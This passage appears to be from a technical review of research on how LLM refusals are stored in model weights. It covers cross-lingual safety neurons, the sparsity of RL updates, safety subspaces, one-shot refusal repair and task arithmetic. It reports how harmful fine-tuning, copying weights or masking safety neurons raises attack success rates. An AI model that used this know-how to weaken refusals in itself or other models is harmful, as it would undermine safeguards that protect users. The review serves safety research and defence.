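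Poppi and colleagues also counted the weights common to all five languages' lists. In Qwen-2, these made up 41% to 46% of each list, depending on the fine-tuning language, compared with 36% to 37% for the overlap with the benign list. The five-language overlap is somewhat larger even though a weight has to be on five lists to count towards it, and on only two to count towards the benign overlap.

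Copying the common weights gives better evidence that they matter. Poppi and colleagues copied them from the English-tuned Qwen-2, where they make up about 9% of the weights, into the aligned model. Violations rose from 0% to 32% in English, from 0% to 20% in Chinese and from 9% to 30% in Bengali. Across the five languages, the increase was roughly two-fifths to two-thirds of the increase from full fine-tuning.

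The equivalent weights from Llama-3.1 even worked in a version of that model that other developers had adapted to Turkish, raising violations in Turkish from 2.9% to 19.4%, although the weights were chosen without using Turkish. So harmful fine-tuning in one language changes weights that affect refusals in others. But these weights are not necessarily indispensable, and freezing them did not prevent harmful fine-tuning from working.

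### Why Zhao and colleagues found little overlap

Zhao and colleagues used harmful queries in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese to look for safety neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They kept only neurons that passed a threshold for every query. Typically, less than 30% of one language's safety neurons were also safety neurons for another language. They infer from this that safety abilities do not transfer between languages.

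| | Poppi and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Single weights | Whole rows or columns of a matrix |
| Size of each list | 20% of weights | Under 1% of parameters |
| Overlap expected by chance | 20% | Under 1% |
| What the score estimates | Effect of a fine-tuning change on harmful answers | Effect of deleting a neuron on the processing of a harmful query |
| Rule for combining examples | Average over examples | Every query must pass |
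| Factor common to all languages | The same weight change | None |
| Reported overlap | 50% to 99% | Typically below 30% |

Both papers use the same formula, one-sided overlap, but their lists differ in length, which explains much of their disagreement. Two lists that each cover 1% of a model's neurons and share 30% of their entries overlap 30 times as much as chance would predict. Two lists that each cover 20% can overlap at most five times as much as chance would predict, even if they are identical. Relative to chance, "minimal" is a rather misleading description of what Zhao and colleagues found.

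Requiring neurons to pass the threshold on every query could also lower the overlap, as it probably did between Li and colleagues' datasets. But neurons missing the threshold at random seem to be a small problem in Zhao and colleagues' set-up, at least within one collection of queries. The number of safety neurons they found in Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 8,912 with 10 queries to 2,329 with 200, but only to 2,314 with 800. If many of the neurons had missed the threshold at random on one query in a thousand, almost half of those would have dropped out between 200 and 800 queries.

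Language seems to make a real difference with this method. When Li and colleagues ran it on ten English datasets, the neuron lists from any two datasets overlapped by at least 48%, although with somewhat different thresholds.

The difference may lie more in how the model processes the text than in how it refuses, though, because a query in Thai needs different processing from one in English before the model can detect whether it is harmful. Zhao and colleagues also found that the safety neurons in the early layers matter most. Deactivating those in the first 10 layers was enough to break refusals in Llama-2 and Mistral, and deactivating those in the first 16 was enough in Llama-3. One would expect a model to handle unfamiliar characters and word order in its early layers.

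*When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. Upadhyaya and Sikdar studied activations instead of weights. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. For each of eight languages, they picked the five features in each layer of three models that best predicted harmful answers, and another five that best predicted harmless ones. In the early layers, the sets for different languages barely overlapped (an average IoU of at most 0.096), but the overlap rose sharply in the middle layers of all three models.

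The two papers' measurements could both be correct. A model may need language-specific neurons to understand a harmful request and then more general weights to decide how to answer it. Zhao and colleagues' inference about transfer is weaker than their overlap result, because they tested the effect of deactivating neurons only on English requests. To test transfer, they would have needed to deactivate the English neurons and count refusals of Thai requests.

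### Masking the neurons shared with English

Two papers from 2026 test more directly what these parameters do. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) rank neurons in the attention matrices by how much the model's output changes without them. For each language, they take the top 3% for harmful requests and exclude any that are also in the top 3% for ordinary requests. A language's shared safety neurons are the remaining neurons that are also on the English list.

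The subtraction removes nearly all the top neurons, because in all three models and all seven languages, more than 90% of the top neurons for ordinary requests were also top neurons for harmful ones. The remaining neurons make up less than 0.3% of those in the attention matrices, and some of them may have scored just above one cut-off and just below the other.

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, argue for looking at connections between neurons rather than single neurons, because a safety signal has to travel through the model. They start with feed-forward neurons that matter for refusals but not for ordinary answers, and connect neurons in adjacent layers in two ways. First, they check whether two neurons tend to be active together more on harmful requests than on ordinary ones. Second, they replace a neuron's activation with its average on ordinary requests and check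 whether this changes the next neuron's activation more than the same intervention on a random neuron does. They call the resulting connections safety pathways.

Both groups then masked what they had found and measured attack success on AdvBench-x, a translated version of AdvBench, with GPT-4o as the judge. Zhang and colleagues' first row is an average over all their languages, including English, which the other rows exclude.

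| Masked components | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Each language's safety neurons (Zhang) | 30% → 67% | 16% → 41% |
| Only the neurons shared with English (Zhang) | 34% → 41% | 18% → 28% |
| Each language's safety pathways (Miao) | 31% → 60% | 33% → 83% |
| Only the pathways shared with English (Miao) | 31% → 53% | 33% → 92% |

Masking the same number of random neurons or pathways changed attack success by less than three points. The shared components therefore support refusals in languages other than English.

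It is less clear how much the shared neurons contribute to safety across languages. Zhang and colleagues say that masking them has an effect comparable to masking all the safety neurons, but their figures show about a third of the effect in Qwen3 and a sixth in Llama. Most of the damage came from neurons that a language did not share with English, perhaps only because there were more of them.

Miao and colleagues found that the shared part played a much larger role, accounting for about three-quarters of the full effect in Llama. In Qwen3, masking only the shared pathways oddly did more damage than masking all of them. Perhaps some of the unshared pathways work against refusals, or perhaps masking all of them left the model less able to write a harmful answer. The two papers studied different parts of the network, so the shared part could really be more important in the feed-forward layers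 than in attention. Testing this would require applying the same method to both.

Both papers also report that attacks tend to succeed less often in languages that share more components with English. They interpret the overlap as transferring safety from English to other languages. But models are usually trained on more text in some languages than in others, and more training in a language could produce both better refusals and more overlap with English. The masking results are better evidence of transfer because they are not confounded by these differences in training.

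### Training the shared neurons

The two groups also trained the models on harmful requests and refusals in several languages, updating only the English safety components. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, this reduced attack success on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in many languages, from 31% to 2% for Llama-3.1 and from 20% to 9% for Qwen3.

The controls weaken this evidence more for Llama than for Qwen3. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same number of random neurons, attack success still fell to 13% in Llama but stayed at 19% in Qwen3. Miao and colleagues found a similar difference with random pathways. In Llama, training random pathways lowered attack success from 32% to 9%, compared with 5% for the safety pathways. In Qwen3, it lowered attack success only from 28% to 27%, compared with 8% for the safety pathways. Llama-3.1 seems able to learn refusals through many different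 weights, so lowering its attack success by training a chosen set is weak evidence that those weights produced its refusals before training.

There is also some doubt about which neurons Zhang and colleagues trained. They report updating 0.51% of Llama-3.1-8B's parameters. Attention accounts for about 1.3 billion of the model's 8 billion weights, so 0.51% of the whole model is roughly 3% of the attention weights. That is the size of the list before subtracting the neurons that also matter for ordinary requests, a step that should have removed about 95% of it. The trained set may therefore have included many of those neurons.

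Both groups then left one language at a time out of the training data and tested the model in that language. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, attack success in Bengali fell from 66% to 13% on one test set and from 73% to 15% on the other. Miao and colleagues' average over five held-out languages in Gemma-2-9B fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on MultiJail. Refusals learned in some languages can therefore carry over to others, but training only in English did not work reliably. When Zhang and colleagues used only English data, attack success on AdvBench-x fell from 30% to 7% in Llama but rose from 8% to 43% in Gemma.

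### Harmful text and harmful images

When a model reads images, the harmful part of a request can be in the image or in the text. In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi and colleagues looked for safety neurons using both kinds of request in ten languages. They scored each feed-forward neuron by its average activation and the size of its outgoing weights. Most of their analysis was on Qwen3-VL-8B.

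Within one language, the neurons for text risks and image risks overlapped by about 70% to 80%, more than those for any of the language pairs that Shi and colleagues highlight. Masking the neurons raised average attack success from 31% to 51% for image risks and from 20% to 58% for text risks, while masking random neurons had little effect.

The high overlap is less surprising because both kinds of request combine an image with words in the same language. A better test would compare harmful images without text to harmful text without images. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* suggests less overlap, since the few safety neurons it found with harmful images seemed tied to surface features of those images.

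Shi and colleagues then tested whether neurons found with one kind of risk could protect against the other. Using neurons found with text risks lowered attack success on image risks by 45% on average, and using neurons found with image risks lowered attack success on text risks by 60%. The researchers suggest that neurons found with image risks are more general because image risks involve more complex cues.

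In a control from another of their experiments, training randomly chosen neurons lowered attack success by 75% for image risks and 62% for text risks, only slightly less than training the identified safety neurons (80% and 72%). The transferred neurons did no better than these random ones. The comparison is rough because the training data may have differed between the two experiments, but it suggests that the transfer results depend at least as much on the training data as on which neurons were trained. Masking the neurons found with text and then testing the model on harmful images would better test whether the two kinds of risk share a mechanism.

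### Whether related languages share more

The clearest evidence that relatedness between languages matters also comes from Shi and colleagues. French, Spanish and German shared about 55% to 60% of their safety neurons in Qwen3-VL, while Chinese shared only about 30% to 40% with the Indo-European languages. Overlap between languages was higher for text risks than for image risks. German and Chinese neurons both helped protect the model in French and Spanish, but the German ones worked better. In some cases, neurons from another language worked better than the language's own, so the method of selecting safety neurons can't be very precise.

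The amount of training data probably does not explain this result by itself, because Chinese is one of the two languages that Shi and colleagues class as high-resource. The alphabet might explain it, since French, Spanish and German share one, along with many similar words, and a model may process them alike for reasons unrelated to ancestry. Finnish and Russian, which are also in the study, could help separate the effects of alphabet and ancestry, because Finnish uses the Latin alphabet but is not Indo-European, while Russian is Indo-European but uses Cyrillic.

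The Qwen-2 results from Poppi and colleagues fit the pattern only partly. English overlaps most with Italian, as expected, but it overlaps more with Chinese than with Bengali, which is distantly related to English. Italian overlaps with Chinese as much as with English. Overlap tracks the model's competence in each language somewhat better than it tracks ancestry. Before fine-tuning, Qwen-2 scored 67% on a knowledge test in English, 65% in Italian and 62% in Chinese, but only 54% in Arabic and 51% in Bengali. The three languages it handles best are also the three that overlap most with each other. Llama-3.1 shows no visible pattern, and Tagalog has the highest overlap with both French and Hindi despite being unrelated to either.

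Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that some of the highest overlaps were between unrelated languages. In the late layers of Qwen2.5, the IoU between Arabic and Russian was 0.52 for features that predict harmful answers, and the IoU between Indonesian and Vietnamese was 0.60 for features that predict harmless answers. English was the most isolated language in the late layers of all three models, with an IoU of at most 0.13 with any other language. Each set has only five features, so one more shared feature changes the IoU a lot. The results for individual pairs are therefore less reliable than the isolation of English, which appears in every model.

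That complicates the idea of English as a bridge between languages. Zhang and Miao and their colleagues define shared components as those a language has in common with English, so their results cannot show whether Thai and Nepali share more components with each other than either shares with English.

Some apparent safety features may also carry information about language. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar replaced the Vietnamese harm features in one layer of Qwen2.5 with Chinese ones and removed the harmless features, the share of Vietnamese text in its answers fell by 61 percentage points. The same intervention in Llama-3.1 left almost all of the text in Vietnamese.

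Languages therefore seem to share some, but not all, of the weights and neurons that refusals depend on. In the Qwen models, related languages tend to share more of them, but Llama-3.1 is a clear exception. A developer who protected only the weights found with English data would probably cover more of the weights that refusals depend on in Italian than in Arabic, and would still have to test each language separately.

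## What different training runs change in common

Most of the experiments so far looked for the weights that safe behaviour depends on. Another approach is to check whether separate training runs change the same weights. If teaching a model to refuse malware requests changed the same weights as teaching it to refuse hate speech requests, protecting that one set of weights might preserve both behaviours. The closest evidence comes from runs that taught chat preferences and mathematics, so it bears on safety only indirectly.

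### How much of a model training changes

Mukherjee and colleagues compared released models before and after training with seven methods, including DPO and several reinforcement learning algorithms. These methods left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained for more than 8,000 steps from the base model, kept 86% of its weights unchanged. The changes were spread fairly evenly across layers and matrices, except in the small normalisation components that rescale signals, which hardly changed.

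The number of weights that training changes seems to depend less on the algorithm than on how closely the training data resemble what the model would write anyway. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers changed over 92% of the weights in Zephyr-7b-beta. Some of these comparisons use public models whose training settings may also differ, so they don't isolate the effect of the data. But they suggest that safety training is not always sparse, since refusals written by people or by another model could change nearly every weight.

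Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two runs while allowing only the weights that had changed in the original run to change again. The restricted runs did at least as well as the originals. After DPO, average accuracy on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests was 41.9% in the restricted run and 40.3% in the original. After PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps, accuracy on a mathematics test was 72.2% in the restricted run and 69.8% in the original. Changing other weights was therefore unnecessary for these tasks.

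The researchers also describe the restricted and original models as nearly identical, because 94.0% of the weights matched after DPO and 90.5% after PRIME. But these figures include the weights outside the list, which match by construction because they had barely moved in the original run and could not move in the restricted one. If the DPO run changed about 19% of the weights, as in the released Tulu model, then 81% matched automatically and about a third of the weights on the list ended up with different values.

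### Overlap between runs

Mukherjee and colleagues compared several DPO training runs of Tulu-3-8B-SFT. They first changed only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training. They then changed only the data, using either the Tulu collection of preferred and rejected answers or a set of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions. In the last comparison, they started from a different model and changed the seed, data and algorithm together.

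| What differed | Weights changed by run A | Weights changed by run B | Share of A's changes also in B (chance) | Share of B's changes also in A (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 36.7% | 36.7% | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) |
| Data (A: Tulu, B: mathematics) | 36.7% | 14.6% | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) |
| Seed, data and algorithm (A: DPO, B: PRIME) | 12.9% | 23.0% | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) |

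Overlap was well above chance in every comparison. But even when two runs used identical data, about 40% of the weights that changed in one did not change in the other. A list of changed weights from a single run therefore includes many that changed by chance.

More surprisingly, changing the data did not lower the overlap relative to chance. Two runs on the Tulu data shared 1.65 times as many changed weights as chance would predict, while the Tulu and mathematics runs shared 1.83 times as many. The comparison slightly favours the mathematics run because it changed fewer weights, and these may be mostly the ones that change most easily. Still, these results show no sign that each kind of data changes its own set of weights.

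The last row can't show the effect of the algorithm because the seed and data changed too. None of the comparisons varied only the algorithm.

The Tulu data cover general preferences about chat answers, and the mathematics data reward correct solutions, so this is close to a comparison of two domains, though neither is specific to safety. If a chat-preference run and a mathematics run change as many of the same weights as two runs on the same chat preferences do, the shared weights are probably not specific to chat, let alone to safety. High overlap between a malware run and a hate-speech run would therefore be weak evidence that the shared weights are specific to safety, unless both runs overlapped less with a mathematics run that changed about as many weights.

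### How much of the sparsity is rounding

Developers usually run these models with weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number, so a change large enough to alter a small weight can be rounded away in a large one.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, estimate that a change to a weight disappears in bfloat16 if it is smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one step usually moves a weight by no more than about 0.000003, so changing the bfloat16 value would take about 26 steps in the same direction. For a weight of 0.0005, the threshold is about 0.000002, so a single step can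 change it.

In experiments with five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step. Yet about 99% of the weights kept the same bfloat16 value from one step to the next, because their updates were too small to change it.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested the role of rounding directly by repeating their training with 32-bit numbers. The resulting models performed identically to the originals, but the updates were no longer sparse. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate, which made the steps larger, and the sparsity largely disappeared there too. A model can therefore learn the same task with or without a sparse update.

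Rounding is probably not the whole explanation. Standard training keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, in which small steps add up. Over 400 steps, a weight of 0.02 could move by as much as 0.0012, about 15 times its rounding threshold. If its bfloat16 value has not changed by the end, the steps must have been much smaller than the maximum or have mostly cancelled out. Zhu and colleagues also argue that precision alone cannot explain the pattern and that something must consistently direct the larger changes towards certain weights.

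The original count of changed weights used one fixed threshold for every weight, which is too coarse for small weights. Zhu and colleagues recounted, treating a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was the same before and after training. By that standard, 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. The contrast that Mukherjee and colleagues reported still holds, but reinforcement learning can change well over half the weights.

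### Why runs change the same weights

Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The runs used different algorithms and different data, which came from mathematics, programming or a mix of subjects. In the layer they examined most closely, the average intersection over union (IoU) between pairs of runs was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

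The effect is smaller than the raw figures suggest. If two lists have the same length, an IoU of 0.58 means that they share about 73% of their weights, while random lists, with an IoU of 0.43, would share about 60%. However, the weights that changed in most of the runs form stripes along particular rows and columns rather than being scattered at random.

Some of the agreement probably comes from weight size. All the runs start from the same model, so the same weights are small in each of them, and small weights cross the rounding threshold more easily. Zhu and colleagues found that the changed weights included more small weights than chance would predict, and fewer of the weights that contribute most to a matrix's leading directions. A better baseline would be random lists with the same mix of weight sizes as the real ones, which would show how much of the overlap weight size doesn't explain.

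Researchers tested the influence of the starting model by rotating and rearranging the weights in two layers without changing what the model computes. When they trained this altered model, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high in the others. They conclude that the geometry of the pretrained model steers training towards certain weights, along directions of low curvature, where the model's behaviour changes slowly. But a rotation also changes which individual weights are small, so the test doesn't separate the effect of geometry from that of weight size.

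On either explanation, the overlap comes from the model that the runs share and does not require the tasks to be similar. The same seems likely for safety training. Zhu and colleagues found that changes similarly avoided the leading directions in versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on preference data, although that data concerned instruction following, not refusals. Lists of changed weights are therefore weak evidence about which weights safety depends on, even when the lists agree, since a weight can change in every run simply because it is easy to change.

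### Sparse updates and low-rank updates

An update is sparse if it changes only a few weights, and low-rank if its changes are combinations of only a few directions. Neither property implies the other.

Suppose an update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix adds the same small number to only the diagonal entries. The update is extremely sparse, changing 4,096 of 16.8 million weights, or 0.02%, but each change affects a different output, so it has the highest possible rank, 4,096. Another update might add the same small number to every entry. It changes all 16.8 million weights, but its rows are identical, so its rank is 1.

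The updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured resemble the diagonal example more than the uniform one. In four models trained with different algorithms, the updates had an average rank of 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. Shenfeld and colleagues also found full-rank updates with every algorithm they tried.

However, rank is a crude measure because it counts every direction equally, no matter how little each contributes. Rounding could also inflate it. If an update adds the same small amount to every weight, bfloat16 would preserve the change in some weights and erase it in others. The resulting scattered pattern would generally have a high rank, even though the original update had a rank of 1. Most of the effect of a nearly full-rank update can therefore still come from a few directions.

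There is some evidence of this for reasoning. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) isolates the largest direction of each matrix's update, scales it up to the size of the whole update, and attributes most of the reasoning gains to it. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes earlier work in which models built this way reasoned about as well as the fully trained ones, and adding more directions made little difference.

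The scaling limits what one can infer. If the largest direction accounts for 4% of an update's squared size, it has to be made five times as large as it was in the real update to match the size of the whole update. The result then shows that an amplified version of the direction is enough for reasoning, but not that the rest of the real update had no effect. It also covers only reasoning, and refusals might not behave the same way.

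### Whether alignment directions are specific to safety

Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether some directions in weight space serve only safety. Several proposed defences assume they do. These defences treat the main directions in which alignment training changes the weights as a safety subspace, then restrict or remove the parts of later fine-tuning updates that fall inside it.

The experiments use four kinds of update:

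- The alignment update is the developer's aligned model minus its base model.
- The safety update is the change from training the base model only on answers labelled safe in BeaverTails.
- The harmful update comes from fine-tuning an already aligned or safety-tuned model on 4,000 unsafe BeaverTails answers.
- The useful update comes from fine-tuning the same model on 20,000 mathematics problems.

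For each matrix, they ranked the directions of the alignment update by size and collected the top $k$ in a matrix $U_k$. They could then split any later update $\Delta$ into a part inside the supposed safety subspace and a part outside it:

$$\Delta_{\text{inside}} = U_kU_k^\top \Delta, \qquad \Delta_{\text{outside}} = (I - U_kU_k^\top)\,\Delta$$

The harmful update did not fall inside the subspace more than the useful one did, though it should have if the subspace were specific to safety. The share of each update's squared size that fell inside grew in proportion to the number of directions, and random directions captured just as much.

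The alignment directions did have a larger effect on behaviour. The table shows the results of keeping only the part of an update that lies along a quarter of the available directions. Accuracy is measured on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after the useful update. Harmfulness is GPT-4o-mini's average rating, from 1 to 5, of answers to AdvBench requests after the harmful update.

| Part of the update kept | Qwen-2.5 1.5B accuracy | Qwen-2.5 1.5B harmfulness | Llama-2 7B accuracy | Llama-2 7B harmfulness |
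|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 47% | 1.55 | 20% | 1.74 |
| Top quarter of alignment directions | 53% | 1.80 | 24% | 2.34 |
| Random quarter of alignment directions | 50% | 1.66 | 23% | 1.91 |
| Quarter of directions from a random matrix | 50% | 1.65 | 23% | 1.91 |
| All | 61% | 2.09 | 30% | 3.41 |

In Qwen, the top alignment directions preserved 43% of the gain in accuracy and 46% of the rise in harmfulness, while random directions preserved about 20% of each. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that any change along the alignment directions has a large effect, whether it makes the model better at mathematics or more harmful.

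The Llama-2 figures fit this interpretation less well. The top directions preserved 36% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for random directions, but 40% of the gain in accuracy, compared with 30% for random directions. The 7B Qwen model shows a similar tendency. This could be noise, because the accuracy gains are small and the figures are rounded to whole points. But alignment directions could also matter somewhat more for safety than for mathematics, even if they matter for both.

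### Removing the alignment directions

In practice, a fine-tuning dataset is more likely to contain a few harmful examples than to be entirely harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update that lay along the top alignment directions. This kind of defence works only if it reduces harmfulness faster than accuracy.

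Removing more directions lowered accuracy and harmfulness together. Targeting the alignment directions reduced accuracy more sharply than removing random ones but reduced harmfulness at a similar rate, so the targeted defence did slightly worse.

Keeping only the part of the update along the alignment directions did not separate the accuracy gain from the rise in harmfulness either. Training on the mixture raised Qwen-2.5 3B's accuracy from 61% to 73% and its harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99. With only the part along the top half of those directions, accuracy was 65% and harmfulness was 1.69, so a third of the accuracy gain and about two-fifths of the rise in harmfulness remained.

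Poor general ability doesn't explain these results. In the two Qwen models the researchers checked, accuracy on a broad knowledge test stayed within about a point across all the projections, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Projecting one layer at a time did not separate safety from mathematics in any of the ten layers they tried in Qwen-2.5 1.5B.

### Comparing the updates with each other

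A safety subspace might still exist outside the top alignment directions. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the leading directions of pairs of updates, using the subspace overlap described in the first section. Alignment training and harmful fine-tuning have opposite effects on safety, but reversing an update doesn't change the subspace it occupies. If both kinds of training mainly acted on a common safety subspace, their updates should therefore overlap more than other pairs.

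All the pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. The useful and harmful updates typically overlapped most, and the alignment and harmful updates were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any of the five models. In the models that the researchers had safety-tuned themselves, the useful and safety updates overlapped most, and much more than the harmful and safety updates did.

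The useful and harmful updates may resemble each other, whatever they teach, because both started from the same aligned model and used the same short training recipe. This can't explain the similarity between the useful and alignment updates, because the alignment update started from the base model and came from the developer's much longer training.

But the safety-tuned models are also a weak test because the safety tuning did not work very well. It lowered Llama-2 7B's harmfulness only from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the developer's aligned version, so the safety update may contain little of what makes a model refuse reliably. Safety-tuning Llama-3.2 1B with DPO gave the same pattern of overlaps, which suggests that the result does not depend on one particular method.

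The study also only tests models with up to 7 billion parameters, and mathematics is the only useful task it includes. Mathematics has little to do with refusing harmful requests, so the large overlap between the mathematics update and the others is striking. Updates for other tasks, such as medical advice or creative writing, might be easier or harder to separate from safety.

### Why a sparse safety region remains possible

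Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear subspaces. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, and the revision added "linearly" to the claim. The narrower wording matters because a small set of weights need not form a small subspace.

Two updates can change entirely different weights and still have a subspace overlap of 1. If all of a model's safety training changed only the diagonal of one matrix, and mathematics training changed only the other entries, the two lists of changed weights would have nothing in common, and freezing the diagonal would completely protect the safety weights. But the safety update would use all 4,096 directions, so its subspace would contain every possible update to the matrix, including the mathematics update. The overlap would therefore be 1, and safety and mathematics would seem inseparable under projection.

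Real updates are less tidy, but those Mukherjee and colleagues measured were also sparse and nearly full-rank. The failure to find a safety subspace is therefore compatible with pruning experiments like Wei and colleagues', in which removing a few per cent of the weights stopped most refusals. The failure is evidence against defences that filter directions, but not direct evidence against those that freeze individual weights.

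The sparse updates don't show that such a safety region exists either. The overlap in changed weights seems to come mostly from the starting model, and neither of the two main studies here compared the weights changed by different kinds of safety training.

### Low-rank safety gradients

A more recent study, *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict the negative result about subspaces. It repaired the safety of fine-tuned models by training them on a single refusal of a request for help bypassing security checks.

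In one test, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics mixed with 100 harmful examples raised attack success from 1.5% to 93.6%. Ten training passes over a single refusal example then lowered it to 0%, while accuracy in mathematics stayed at 84.7%. In Mistral-7B, attack success was 23.6% before fine-tuning and 97.0% after, and the same repair lowered it to 17.3%.

To explain this, they examined the gradient of the loss on a refusal, which gives the direction in which training would move each weight. In four models, the top 20 directions accounted for 86% to 95% of the gradient's squared size. Moving the weights along only those 20 directions restored safety to its level before harmful fine-tuning. The directions from a single refusal also overlapped strongly with those from 256 refusals, scoring 0.75 to 0.94 on the measure Ponkshe and colleagues used.

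Some of this would probably be true of any short text. Each token contributes one direction to the gradient of a weight matrix, so in exact arithmetic the rank can't exceed the number of tokens. A request and refusal totaling 40 tokens would have a gradient with at most 40 directions, whatever they were about. The overlap scores are also hard to judge without knowing how many directions the comparison includes, since large subspaces overlap heavily by chance. Comparing safety gradients with gradients from equally short, harmless answers would show whether they are unusual.

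A gradient describes the best small step from one set of weights. An alignment update is the sum of thousands of steps, taken from different weights and on many kinds of data, so it may not have low rank even if each step does.

Restoring refusals does not require directions that serve only safety. Zhang and colleagues show that a few directions are enough to restore them, and Ponkshe and colleagues find that the main alignment directions also matter for mathematics. These findings are compatible if a small correction along shared directions restores refusals without changing the model enough to damage its other skills. Filtering does more damage because it discards part of everything the model learned from fine-tuning, so adding a correction may work where filtering fails.

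Repairing a model gives better evidence about whether different kinds of harm have something in common. Zhang and colleagues took a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat that complied with 95.2% of harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning, and trained it on a single refusal from one category. They then tested it on requests from 11 categories. Training on a refusal about malware lowered compliance to 16.4%, one about hate and violence to 12.4%, and one about illegal activity to 0.6%. General refusals lowered it the most, to 0.3% or less.

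The model could probably still recognise the ten other kinds of harm, since a single refusal can hardly teach it to do so, and the training restored a common step between recognising harm and refusing. This fits the evidence from Llama-2-chat that the removable weights are heavily involved in starting a refusal. The directions that repair refusals may therefore be only a small part of what refusals depend on, because the repair relies on everything that harmful fine-tuning left intact.

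## Adding, subtracting and merging safety updates

Training on a single refusal repairs a damaged model by adding a small update to its weights. A developer can instead add an update computed earlier on another copy of the model. If an update made with one set of harmful requests also restores refusals of very different requests, or repairs models damaged by other kinds of training, the different kinds of damage probably have something in common. But adding an update can succeed or fail for several reasons, only some of which involve shared weights.

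### How updates add up

Task arithmetic, which dates from 2022, treats the effect of a training run as something one can add to a model or take away. Researchers also call a run's update its task vector, $\tau$. One can apply it to the starting model $\theta_0$ at any strength:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\,\tau$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 reproduces the trained model, 0.5 moves the weights halfway there, and a negative value moves them in the opposite direction. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) describes how adding the updates for several tasks can improve a model on all of them, and how subtracting one makes it worse at that task. The simplest kind of model merging averages the weights of two models trained from the same starting weights, which is the same as adding half of each update to those weights.

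Two updates interfere if adding one reduces the effect of the other. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests with its safety update and 80% once it also has a mathematics update, the interference is 15 points. Suppose a model has three weights and its safety update is (0.4, 0, 0). What happens when one adds a mathematics update depends on which weights that update changes:

- If it is (0, 0.3, 0), the sum is (0.4, 0.3, 0), and both changes survive intact.
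- If it is (−0.4, 0.3, 0), the sum is (0, 0.3, 0), and the safety change has gone.
- If it is (0.4, 0.3, 0), the sum is (0.8, 0.3, 0), which overshoots on the first weight. The average is (0.4, 0.15, 0), which keeps the shared change at full size and halves the other one.

Merging two updates can work because they change different weights, or because they change the same weights in the same way. A successful merge is therefore evidence that the updates interfere little with each other, but not that they share parameters.

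Updates that share no weights can also interfere, because each layer of a network acts on the output of the layers before it. Suppose two weights in successive layers, both starting at 1, multiply a signal that a request is harmful. Safety training raises the first weight to 2, which doubles the signal. If another update lowers the second weight to 0.5, the signal returns to its old strength. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, who worked with models that connect images and text, conclude that task arithmetic depends on "weight disentanglement", which roughly means that adding one task's update does not change the model's behaviour on the other tasks' inputs.

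Overlap seems to make interference more likely. In *Localize-and-Stitch*, He, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on twelve ordinary tasks such as judging sentiment. For each task, they searched for 1% of the weights whose changes alone could give the original model the new skill. These small regions recovered over 99% of the fine-tuned performance. For two tasks that conflict when merged, larger regions with more overlap made the merged model worse.

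Most pairs of regions had an IoU below 0.05, compared with about 0.005 by chance. The sentiment tasks overlapped more, and on the weights they shared, the cosine between their updates was almost 1, meaning the updates pointed in nearly the same direction. He et al. warn that a high cosine means little if two regions share hardly any weights. The low overlap also doesn't prove that most tasks need different weights, because the search finds one sufficient region and there may be others.

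Across the twelve tasks, average performance was 0.81 for the separate models, 0.56 after averaging all their weights, and 0.76 after copying only the small regions into the original model. Averaging lowers performance partly because it shrinks each task's changes to a twelfth of their size, which would happen even if the changes didn't conflict. Task arithmetic with a tuned scale scored 0.68.

### Restoring refusals with a safety vector

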